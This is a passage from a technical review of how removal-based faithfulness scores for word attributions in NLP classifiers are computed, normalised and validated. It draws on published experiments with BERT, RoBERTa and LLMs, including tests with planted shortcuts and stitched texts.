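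For longer texts they use beam search, an approximate method adapted from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). To find the upper limit with a beam size of 5, the search first removes each word on its own and keeps the five words with the largest falls. It then extends each of these five partial orders by every remaining word, keeps the five orders with the largest total fall so far, and repeats this until no words are left. A second search keeps the smallest totals to find the lower limit.

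With a beam size of $B$, the two searches take about $BN^2$ runs. For BERT on an A100 graphics processor, they took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about 10 minutes for one of 512 tokens. At a minute each, 1,000 reviews would take about 17 hours. But the limits don't depend on the attribution, so they can be reused for every method tested on the same classifier and texts, as long as the test removes words in the same way.

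To choose a beam size, Edin and colleagues double it until the limits stop changing. A size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in AG-News affect the prediction only when deleted together, so a narrow search discards the right combinations too early. If the beam is too small, the range between the limits is too narrow, and an attribution could score above 1.

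Zhou and Shah's results show how useful an upper limit can be. They tested a RoBERTa classifier on SST sentences, deleting words one at a time. LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.682 is hard to judge alone, but random rankings scored 0.218 and the best rankings found by a search with a beam size of 100 scored 0.740, so LIME was close to the top of the range. The search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so somewhat higher comprehensiveness may be possible. With a beam size of 1, the search still reached 0.717 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. The exhaustive search by Hase and colleagues provided the same kind of reference point.

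### Limits and rankings for real classifiers

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve publicly available classifiers. Six were sentiment classifiers, made by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on each of SST-2, IMDB and Yelp (business reviews). Three others classified AG-News articles, and three classified SNLI sentence pairs. The tests replaced tokens with the mask token, or with the end-of-text token for GPT-2.

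An exact calculation on 339 Yelp reviews, with a median length of 5 words, put the upper limit of comprehensiveness at around 0.3 for the RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for the BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

Normalising can reverse a comparison between classifiers. DecompX is a method that traces each token's contribution through all the layers of a transformer. When it was tested on the same short reviews, one classifier had higher raw comprehensiveness than another (0.61 against 0.51) but lower comprehensiveness after exact normalisation (0.69 against 0.84).

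For longer texts, they ranked the classifiers for a given method, and the methods for a given classifier. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, to measure how much normalising changed these rankings.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, classifiers | Comprehensiveness, methods | Sufficiency, classifiers | Sufficiency, methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
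| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rankings of classifiers changed more than rankings of methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the classifiers did not change at all, although Edin and colleagues call the pattern consistent across all datasets. The difference is small for comprehensiveness on SST-2, at 0.89 against 0.90. The strongest evidence comes from sufficiency on the three sentiment datasets and from comprehensiveness on AG-News, which had only three classifiers to rank.

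Normalising, like dividing by the null difference, can change how two methods rank over a dataset but not on a single text. A one-word review has only one possible deletion order, so its upper and lower limits are equal and its normalised score is undefined.

Edin and colleagues conclude that normalising scores is probably unnecessary for comparing attribution methods on one classifier and one dataset, but they say they tested too few models, tasks and datasets to rule out exceptions. They recommend normalising for any comparison between classifiers, including two of the same design trained with different random seeds. They did not compare seeds, so they base the recommendation about seeds on their argument about limits.

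Large differences between classifiers remained after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that this RoBERTa classifier is a poor fit for the assumptions of attribution methods, such as that words contribute independently. Another possible reason, as in the AND model, is that a good attribution can fall short of the upper limit when words depend on each other.

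### Cheaper corrections

The null difference of Carton and colleagues is how far the probability falls when every word is deleted, and measuring it takes only one extra run per text. They note that it depends on the balance of classes in the data and on the classifier's bias terms and calibration, so dividing scores by it removes some of the differences that make classifiers hard to compare. But each of the four toy models outputs 1 with all its inputs and 0 with none. Their null difference is therefore always 1, and dividing by it leaves their unequal scores unchanged.

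*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), which introduced the recursive version of ROAR, compares attributions with a random ranking. Its measure, RACU, is the area between the performance curves for random removal and for removal by attribution, divided by the largest area possible. The area would be largest if performance dropped at once to its level with every word masked. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) warns that areas without such a correction can't be compared between models. It also warns that RACU can't be read as a percentage when attributions have signs. This is probably because removing only the evidence for a class can push performance below its level with every word masked.

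RACU measures how much better than random an attribution is, but it doesn't give all perfect attributions the same score. It gives 0.25 for the outputs of the first linear model and 0.55 for those of the second. An immediate drop to the final level is possible only for a classifier that relies on a single word or needs all its words together, so classifiers that spread their reliance over several words get lower values.

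### Changing the classifier while the explanation stays the same

Some experiments change the classifier but keep the highlighted words the same. Carton and colleagues scored the same human rationales with several kinds of classifier. In five of six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler models, although RoBERTa was the most accurate. However, the rationales scored better on comprehensiveness with RoBERTa. The classifiers may well use different words, so the rationales may be more faithful to some classifiers than to others, but neither score shows how much of the difference comes from this.

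In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed only how a classifier responds to altered text. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether an input was a full review, the top-ranked words alone, or a review without its top-ranked words. Full reviews went to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stayed the same. When the second model detected that the top-ranked words were missing, the combined system gave the predicted class a probability of 0.

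On long film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens removed, this manipulation raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 with the original classifier. Normalising would probably not reveal the manipulation, because an attribution is already near the upper limit when removing its highlighted tokens sends the probability to 0. Such a system would have to be built deliberately, but it shows that a higher score can come entirely from the classifier's behaviour on incomplete text.

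Researchers still compare raw scores. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for LIME and Kernel SHAP. Two of the four authors also worked on normalised AOPC, but this study reports raw scores. The table shows LIME's results for three of the models, which were prompted to classify SST-2.

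| Model | Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0 | 0.919 | 0.354 | 0.367 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16 | 0.843 | 0.280 | 0.216 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16 | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.248 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 | 0.573 | 0.269 | 0.217 |

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that removing layers often makes explanations less faithful. They also point out that a fall in the model's average confidence tends to lower both scores. That would make comprehensiveness worse and sufficiency better, as happened with Qwen. With Llama, comprehensiveness more than doubled even though the model's accuracy had fallen to chance. LIME may explain a broken model more faithfully than a working one, but a change in the range of possible scores seems at least as likely. We can't tell from the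 scores without knowing the lowest and highest possible scores for each pruned model.

### The effect of text length

The length of a text affects its score even if the classifier uses the same words in the same way. Suppose the first linear model had 16 more inputs with weights of zero, like a review with 16 words of filler. A perfect attribution would rank the four useful inputs first, so the output would be zero after they were removed and stay there for the remaining 16 steps. The model's comprehensiveness would rise from 0.75 to 0.95, and the second model's would rise from 0.90 to 0.98. The gap between them would shrink from 0.15 to 0.03.

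Edin and colleagues suggest that normalising changed their results less on longer texts probably because of this dilution. If most words are irrelevant, most steps have no further effect, so sufficiency approaches zero and comprehensiveness approaches the fall in the predicted class's probability when the text is empty. That fall can be close to one, but it is well below one if the classifier favours the predicted class by default.

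A test at a fixed percentage depends on length in a different way, since the top 20% is about 4 words of the median SST-2 sentence but 26 of the median IMDB review. In the first linear model, 20% of the four inputs rounds to one, and removing it lowers the output by 0.4. When the 16 filler inputs are added, 20% is four inputs, and removing them lowers the output by the full 1.0. Length can also make the drop smaller, when a long review repeats the same opinion so often that enough of it remains after the removal.

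Whether removing words has a stronger effect on one dataset or another can depend on the measure. In Enguehard's tests of integrated gradients with DistilBERT and a mask baseline, the comprehensiveness score was better on IMDB than on SST-2, but the log-odds score was worse. Neither measure shows which dataset had the more faithful attributions.

### The range of the log-odds score

Edin and colleagues did not study the log-odds score, but it should have the same problem, and its range probably varies even more. Hsia and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness for a text must lie between $c-1$ and $c$, where $c$ is the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. The log-odds score can range from minus infinity to $-\log c$. In practice, its lower end depends on how small a probability the classifier gives its original prediction once the top k% of words are missing.

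Two classifiers may both give a review a probability of 0.98 for "positive" but differ on an empty input, where the first gives "positive" 0.50 and the second gives it 0.12. If removing words only moves each classifier back to its empty-input probability, a perfect attribution can score no better than −0.67 for the first and −2.10 for the second. The score also depends on the classifier's original confidence and its calibration.

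One could normalise the log-odds score at a fixed k by finding the best and worst sets of k words. The median SST-2 sentence has 3,876 ways to choose 4 words out of 19, which is few enough to try them all. For 26 words out of 132, there are far too many sets, and only an approximate search would work. This is only a suggestion by analogy with normalised AOPC, and the score would still be sensitive to a few probabilities that fall close to zero.

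### Which comparisons remain sound

Researchers can use raw scores to compare two attribution methods on the same classifier and texts if the test removes the same number of words in the same way, because both methods then have the same limits on every text. They can also use raw scores to check whether one method beats another on several classifiers or datasets, since each comparison is made within a single classifier and dataset. For example, raw scores can support a claim that LIME outperforms integrated gradients for both BERT and RoBERTa. Researchers need at least normalised scores to claim that LIME is more faithful for BERT than for RoBERTa.

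Averaging raw scores over datasets causes the same problem, even for a single classifier design, because the datasets with the widest ranges influence the average most. For example, a dataset where scores can run from 0 to 0.8 would have more influence than one where they can run from 0 to 0.2.

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, raw comprehensiveness | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
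| Method B, raw comprehensiveness | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Method A, normalised | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Method B, normalised | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Method A has the better raw average because its small advantage on the first dataset affects the average more than method B's large advantage on the second.

Averages of log-odds scores are riskier still, because the score has no fixed lower limit. In Enguehard's mask-baseline results, integrated gradients scored far better on SST-2 than on Rotten Tomatoes with DistilBERT, but slightly worse with BERT. Both datasets contain single sentences from the same source, so the attribution method and the texts are unlikely to explain the reversal. An average over the two datasets would depend mainly on SST-2 for DistilBERT and slightly more on Rotten Tomatoes for BERT.

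## Testing whether the score prefers the better attribution

Since nobody knows the true contribution of each word in an ordinary review, researchers have to check removal scores indirectly. They compare real attributions with random ones, examine the logic of the tests, try to raise the scores without improving the explanations, and train classifiers to rely on words they chose.

### Comparison with random rankings

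Two measures can contradict each other on the same text. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", classified by a convolutional network. Of four attribution methods, LIME ranked best and leave-one-out worst by the share of words removed before the prediction changed, but these two rankings were reversed when the methods were scored by sufficiency.

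To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues define the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two attributions, $u$ and $v$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. Estimating this probability requires pairs in which one attribution is known to be better. Chan and colleagues paired an attribution from a real method (LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients) with random scores for the same text. They argue that the real attribution is very likely to be more faithful because it draws on the classifier's behaviour.

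The table shows how often each measure favoured the real attribution in 8,000 pairs for each classifier and dataset. The averages also include AG-News. Correlation compares each word's score with the probability after removing only that word. Monotonicity adds the words back, lowest-ranked first, and compares their scores with the rising probability.

| Measure | BERT, SST (%) | BERT, IMDB (%) | BERT, average (%) | Convolutional network, average (%) | Runs per IMDB review |
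|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 193 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 65.2 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 79 |
| Correlation | 65.5 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 193 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 14.8 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

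Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and needed few runs.

The log-odds score was not among the six measures, but the result for comprehensiveness partly applies to it. Two attributions of the same text share the same original probability, so both measures compare them only by the probability after removal, and a lower probability gives a better score. The two measures therefore have the same diagnosticity if they use the same k and remove words in the same way. The table's figures for comprehensiveness don't apply exactly to the log-odds score, because Chan and colleagues averaged comprehensiveness over five values of k. Diagnosticity also compares attributions one text at a time, so it can't detect the main weakness of the log-odds score, which is that a few texts whose probability falls close to zero can dominate the average.

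The last row is below 50% mainly because ties count as failures. Removing one word seldom changes the prediction, so both attributions usually score zero. The real attribution scored higher in 14.8% of pairs. In Zhou and Shah's experiments with RoBERTa on SST, removing a random word changed 3.4% of predictions. If the rate was similar here, the random attribution scored higher in at most 3.4% of pairs, and the measure was right in at least 81% of the pairs that weren't tied.

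Beating random scores is a weak test, because researchers mostly use removal scores to choose between real methods, such as two versions of integrated gradients. A measure that separates LIME from noise may be unable to separate LIME from SHAP. The two measures that contradicted each other on the "cop story" sentence both passed the random test for the same network on SST, with diagnosticities of 64% and 72%.

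The test also assumes that the real attribution is the better one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 5% would allow an error larger than the 3-point gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for BERT. The real attributions Chan and colleagues use include gradients averaged over each embedding's dimensions, which do poorly in the planted-word tests below.

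Comprehensiveness has a diagnosticity of 75% on SST here but 41% in Zhao and Aletras's similar comparison, so diagnosticity seems to depend heavily on the attribution methods and other details of the setup.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) has a more reliable way to tell which of two explanations is better. It edits facts stored in a language model, so we know which explanation fits the edited model. But it tests explanations written in ordinary language, not word attributions.

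### The circularity argument

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a removal test is itself an attribution method, since deleting a single word and recording the fall in probability gives that word's leave-one-out score. They conclude that using a removal test to judge another method measures how similar the two methods are, not how faithful either one is.

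They tested leave-one-out, input marginalization and HEDGE on SST-2 with a BERT classifier. Input marginalization uses BERT's suggestions to fill the gap left by each removed word. HEDGE, the hierarchical method of Chen, Zheng and Ji, scores spans of text with the other words replaced by pad tokens. The tests altered 20% of the words, either deleting them or replacing them with words sampled from BERT's suggestions. An attribution scores better when the log-odds fall further and the area under the probability curve is smaller.

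| Method | Fall, words deleted | Area, words deleted | Fall, words replaced | Area, words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 |

Leave-one-out scores better when the test deletes words, and input marginalization scores better when BERT replaces them, as Pham and colleagues also found. The two methods rank in the same order whether the score is the fall or the area.

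Ju and colleagues then designed a test that HEDGE would win, replacing the unimportant words with pad tokens. HEDGE scored 0.978, against 0.935 for leave-one-out and 0.928 for input marginalization. This is weaker evidence of circularity, because the test also changed which words it removed. It resembles a sufficiency test, and a method can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness even if the replacement is unbiased.

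They conclude that researchers should never use removal tests to compare attributions. That seems too strong. HEDGE came last in all four tests in the table, so the result did not always depend on the replacement. The fall in probability after a deletion is also a fact about the classifier, whatever the measuring procedure is called.

Resemblance to leave-one-out also does not guarantee a good score when a test removes several words. In Zhou and Shah's tests, which deleted words outright, leave-one-out scored 0.509 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.612 for SHAP. LIME and SHAP remove words in groups, which makes them better at finding redundant words.

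The argument still shows that the way words are removed is part of what the test measures. Shanklin and colleagues make this precise by splitting a faithfulness measure into its comparisons, the rule for assessing each one, and the method of combining the results. For one text, the log-odds score compares the text with a version missing its top k% of words. The rule is the log ratio of the two probabilities, and there is only one result to combine. When Ju and colleagues changed the comparisons, a different attribution method scored best.

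On this view, "faithfulness" doesn't settle such choices, and the purpose of the explanation has to justify them. Evidence that a measure is reliable, such as high diagnosticity, doesn't show that it measures the right thing. A developer has a reason to delete words when asking what happens if users leave them out, and to use substitutes when asking why "routine" counted for more than a likely alternative.

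### Optimising the score directly

If a removal score measures the quality of an attribution, one could search for the ranking with the best score. Hase and colleagues did this with several search methods, and Zhou and Shah do it with their beam search. They say an attribution "solves" a measure when no other attribution of the same text scores higher on it. Leave-one-out, for example, solves the top-word measure.

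A measure may stop being a good one once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this in the rankings from their search, which maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on SST. They first scored the rankings with measures the search had not used.

| Method | Top word changes the prediction (%) | Words removed before the prediction changes (%) | Rank correlation as words return |
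|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0 | 25.2 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 25.5 | 28.1 | 0.342 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4 | 40.6 | 0.396 |
| Gradient norm | 10.5 | 54.5 | 0.521 |
| Random | 3.4 | 72.3 | 0.599 |

The search did best on the share of words removed, where lower is better, and came close to the best on the top-word measure. But these measures also work by removing words, so they provide little independent support.

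The measure in the last column adds the words back from the lowest-ranked to the highest and checks whether the probability rises steadily. Higher is supposed to be better, but random rankings score highest, which Zhou and Shah call a fundamental flaw in the measure. A good ranking probably scores poorly because the probability stays nearly flat until the last few words return, whereas a random ranking spreads the important words out. Monotonicity, a nearly identical measure, had one of the highest diagnosticities in Chan and colleagues' tests. It uses the sizes of the attribution scores, not just their order, so it can give a high score to an attribution whose few high values match a sudden rise in probability.

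Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search's high scores depended on accidents, such as a word that matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence. If so, small changes to a ranking should sharply reduce its score. When they added random noise to each word's rank, the search's rankings lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but remained the best, even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks.

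They conclude that being able to optimise the score is an advantage. Anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality should use the search to produce explanations, instead of designing another method and hoping that it scores well. Any definition of importance can also serve as a test, by measuring how far other attributions are from the ones it produces.

This is a good argument for using the search to find which words change the output when they are missing. But the search's high score is not evidence of faithfulness in any wider sense, because the search would score highly even on a bad measure. Zhou and Shah accept that choosing between definitions requires outside grounds, and they propose judging explanations by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious pattern.

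### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around a BERT classifier that raises scores without a real improvement. The wrapper uses a second model to detect altered reviews and overrides the classifier's output for them.

For a sentiment classifier, this detector has to distinguish five cases, because each of the two kinds of altered text can come from a positive or a negative prediction. The wrapper sets the predicted class's probability to 0 when the top-ranked words are missing and to 1 when only those words are left. On long film reviews, the detector was right 91% to 94% of the time for real attributions and 85% of the time for random highlights.

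The original classifier had left a lot of room for this. Without the top 10% of tokens, it still gave its original prediction an average probability of 0.78, and the wrapper cut this to below 0.05. With only the top 10%, the average was already 0.86, so sufficiency could improve much less. The two scores also share a limit, because the probability for the full text cancels when one subtracts sufficiency from comprehensiveness:

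$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y}\mid r_k) - p(\hat{y}\mid x \setminus r_k) \le 1$$

The wrapper raised this difference from an average of 0.14 to 0.78. It also reversed the order of the three real methods on comprehensiveness.

| Method | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |

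Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each method, so the right-hand column compares three different systems. Attention needs only the full review, so the wrapper leaves its highlights unchanged. But LIME runs the classifier on texts with missing words, so applying it to the wrapped system could produce different highlights.

They did not test the log-odds score, but it would be even easier to inflate because it can improve without limit. A wrapper that returned a probability of 0.01 for every remainder would score about −4.6 if the classifier had been nearly certain of the full reviews. Returning 0.000001 instead would triple the score to −13.8 but improve comprehensiveness by less than 0.01.

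Training a separate evaluator on masked texts doesn't prevent inflation either. EVAL-X uses such an evaluator to check whether the highlighted words predict the label. In each review, Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten highlighted words and 92.4% accurate with 100, compared with 92.5% for full reviews. The highlights scored well even though they depended only on the classifier's prediction and on word counts, not on how the classifier had reached that prediction.

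Even without such a wrapper, a team that chose or trained classifiers to get good removal scores might end up with one that merely reacts strongly to missing words.

### Planted words

To get known answers, one can train a classifier on data where a planted word decides the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added 20% more examples to SST-2 and IMDB. Each new example was a real text with invented tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depended only on those tokens. They used three kinds of shortcut:

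- A single token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by their order.

They then checked that the classifier had learned the shortcut. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, the modified BERT classifier was at least 99.7% accurate, while a classifier trained on the original data was right half the time. The modified BERT classifier still worked normally on ordinary texts, where its accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

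An attribution should rank the planted tokens highest. For the single-token shortcut, the table gives the share of planted tokens that BERT attributions ranked first. For the other shortcuts, it gives the share they ranked in the top two. Integrated gradients used logits, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts per example.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, order | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, order |
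|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, pad baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Mean gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

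The gradient norm does best on the planted words, although it ranked far below LIME in Zhou and Shah's removal tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.327. For integrated gradients, the planted-word results agree with the removal scores, since the mask baseline beats the pad baseline in five of the six columns, as it did in Enguehard's results. This is useful confirmation because Bastings and colleagues scored the attributions without removing any words.

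The gradient norm may have an advantage here because it ignores direction, as does the list of correct answers. When the order of two tokens decides the label, the classifier needs both, but a signed method may score one of them as counter-evidence and rank it last.

The results also depend on the classifier. With a recurrent network on SST-2, gradient times input found the single token every time, compared with 29% of the time with BERT. With the same recurrent network, the gradient norm found 95% of the single tokens but only half of the tokens in the two more complicated shortcuts. All these results come from one training run per classifier.

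Zhou and Shah ran planted tests of their own on SST. They gave every text a random label, then planted words that matched the label. One version inserted a single word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", and another inserted a whole sentence. A third replaced common words, for example changing every article to "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The table compares comprehensiveness for an ordinary classifier with the share of planted words found.

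| Method | Comprehensiveness | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

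Comprehensiveness predicts these results only roughly. Beam search ranks first on comprehensiveness but below LIME, leave-one-out and the gradient norm on inserted sentences. On replaced words, leave-one-out does worst of the real methods, probably because about 27% of the words carry the label, so removing one leaves many others that still carry it.

Zhou and Shah also planted text for only one of the two labels. Beam search then found 92% of the words in inserted sentences, the most of any method. They attribute this to a closer match with the removal scores, since deleting the inserted sentence turns the text into a typical example of the other label. When both labels have planted text, deleting it doesn't do this. So how well a removal score agrees with the known answer can depend on how the text was planted, even on the same dataset.

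### Texts stitched from sentences of different classes

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing classifier instead of training a special one. It joins sentences that the classifier labels correctly, half from a target class and half from other classes, in random order. Evidence for the target class should then lie in the target sentences, and evidence against it in the others.

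The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that has the right sign for its sentence:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{T^+ + O^-}{T^+ + T^- + O^+ + O^-}$$

$T$ stands for the target sentences and $O$ for the others, and the signs mark positive and negative scores. Each term is the sum of the absolute values of those scores, divided by the length of the sentence. If a stitched text has one sentence of each kind, with $T^+ = 0.6$, $T^- = 0.1$, $O^+ = 0.1$ and $O^- = 0.4$, the score is 1.0/1.2 = 0.83. The printed definitions leave out the absolute values. Without them, this example would get a perfect score of 1, so anyone implementing the measure should add them.

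The table shows average scores for DistilBERT classifiers. Mariotti and colleagues joined four sentences for SST-2 and two short reviews for IMDB. Random attributions score about 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 |
| Mean gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, GradientShap | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As a check, they applied integrated gradients to a network with random weights, and the average score fell to 0.51. Changing the order of the sentences made no significant difference.

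Integrated gradients scored high and gradient times input scored low, which agrees with removal scores for DistilBERT on SST-2. GradientShap did no better than chance, which is odd. With a single baseline and no added noise, it estimates the same integral as integrated gradients by sampling random points, so it should approach the same attributions. The noise, or too few samples, may explain its low score.

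The main weakness is that the known answer applies to whole sentences, not words. An attribution that gave all the credit to "the" in a positive sentence and all the blame to "a" in a negative one would score 1. Mariotti and colleagues also point out that a mostly positive review can contain criticism, so a correct attribution may lose points for marking that criticism as negative. The classifiers learned from single reviews, so a stitched text is also out of distribution, even though each sentence in it is intact.

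### Preferences where there is nothing to explain

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT on sequences of 20 random tokens, such as periods and commas, with random labels. The tokens carried no evidence about the labels, and the classifiers performed at chance level. Over many sequences, the top-ranked token should therefore appear equally often at every position. Kamp and colleagues measured departures from this uniform distribution with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

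For BERT on sequences of periods and commas, the distance averaged over ten random seeds was 0.53 for plain gradients and 0.11 for integrated gradients. Plain gradients strongly favoured certain positions, such as the start of the sequence with ModernBERT. Other methods favoured certain tokens, such as periods over commas. With ModernBERT, preferences for positions tended to be weaker and preferences for particular tokens stronger.

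Kamp and colleagues then calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency on sequences of punctuation marks. Every method scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both, so the scores did not show that plain gradients were the most biased method. They conclude that the two measures can't detect such biases when a classifier has failed to learn its task.

That warning is fair for sufficiency, where a score of zero normally looks excellent. But the comprehensiveness score was correct, because the output barely depended on any token and no attribution could have found one whose removal mattered much. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating near-zero scores as a sign that the problem lies with the classifier rather than the attribution. It is also unclear how much of the position preference is a fault of the method, since a classifier with random labels may be slightly more sensitive to its first token.

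They also tested classifiers that had learned to decide whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences of the same class, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. BERT's top-ranked words came slightly more often from the last sentence, especially in texts without causal language. Position preferences can thus remain in a classifier that works well, but they were much weaker here than on the random sequences.

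### Do planted cases carry over to ordinary reviews?

The table below collects results for SST or SST-2. The planted-token column averages the three kinds of shortcut that Bastings and colleagues used. The columns use different classifiers, so only the order within each column means much.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Planted tokens, BERT | Stitched texts, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
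| LIME | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 (zero baseline) | 0.39 (zero), 0.67 (mask) | 0.92 (unknown-word token) |
| Gradient norm | 0.33 | 0.99 | not tested |

LIME does well on all the tests, which is stronger evidence for it than doing well on any one of them. The gradient norm does very well or badly depending on whether the test plants words or removes them.

Ordinary reviews sometimes contain something like a planted word. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of the review. The planted tests are directly relevant to finding patterns of that kind, and they favour the gradient norm for BERT.

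A planted token decides the label and no other word opposes it, so a method loses nothing by ignoring the sign. Most reviews aren't like this. On a mixed review, such as the one with "gorgeous photography" and "a lifeless script", ignoring the sign could mislead someone who wanted to know why the verdict was positive. The planted tests therefore don't show that the gradient norm's poor removal scores on ordinary reviews are wrong.

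These experiments also leave out the most direct check, which is to calculate removal scores on a classifier with planted words and see whether the attributions that find those words score better. A log-odds test at 20% would be too coarse for this. It removes about four words from the median SST-2 sentence, so it would remove a single planted token whether the attribution ranked it first or fourth. A fair check would have to start by removing one word and gradually remove more, or plant several words of different strengths.

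## Random controls, sampling error and what to report

A removal score is an average over a sample of reviews, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. Random choices in the attribution method and in the classifier's training add further variation. Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to check whether chance alone could explain the difference between their scores. Testing whether either method picks better words than a random draw requires a separate control.

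### Comparing two methods on the same reviews

The most informative comparison applies both methods to the same classifier and the same reviews, removes the same number of words in the same way, and subtracts one result from the other within each review. If $\ell_i^A$ and $\ell_i^B$ are the log ratios of methods A and B on review $i$, the difference and the standard error of its mean over $n$ reviews are

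$$d_i = \ell_i^A - \ell_i^B \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

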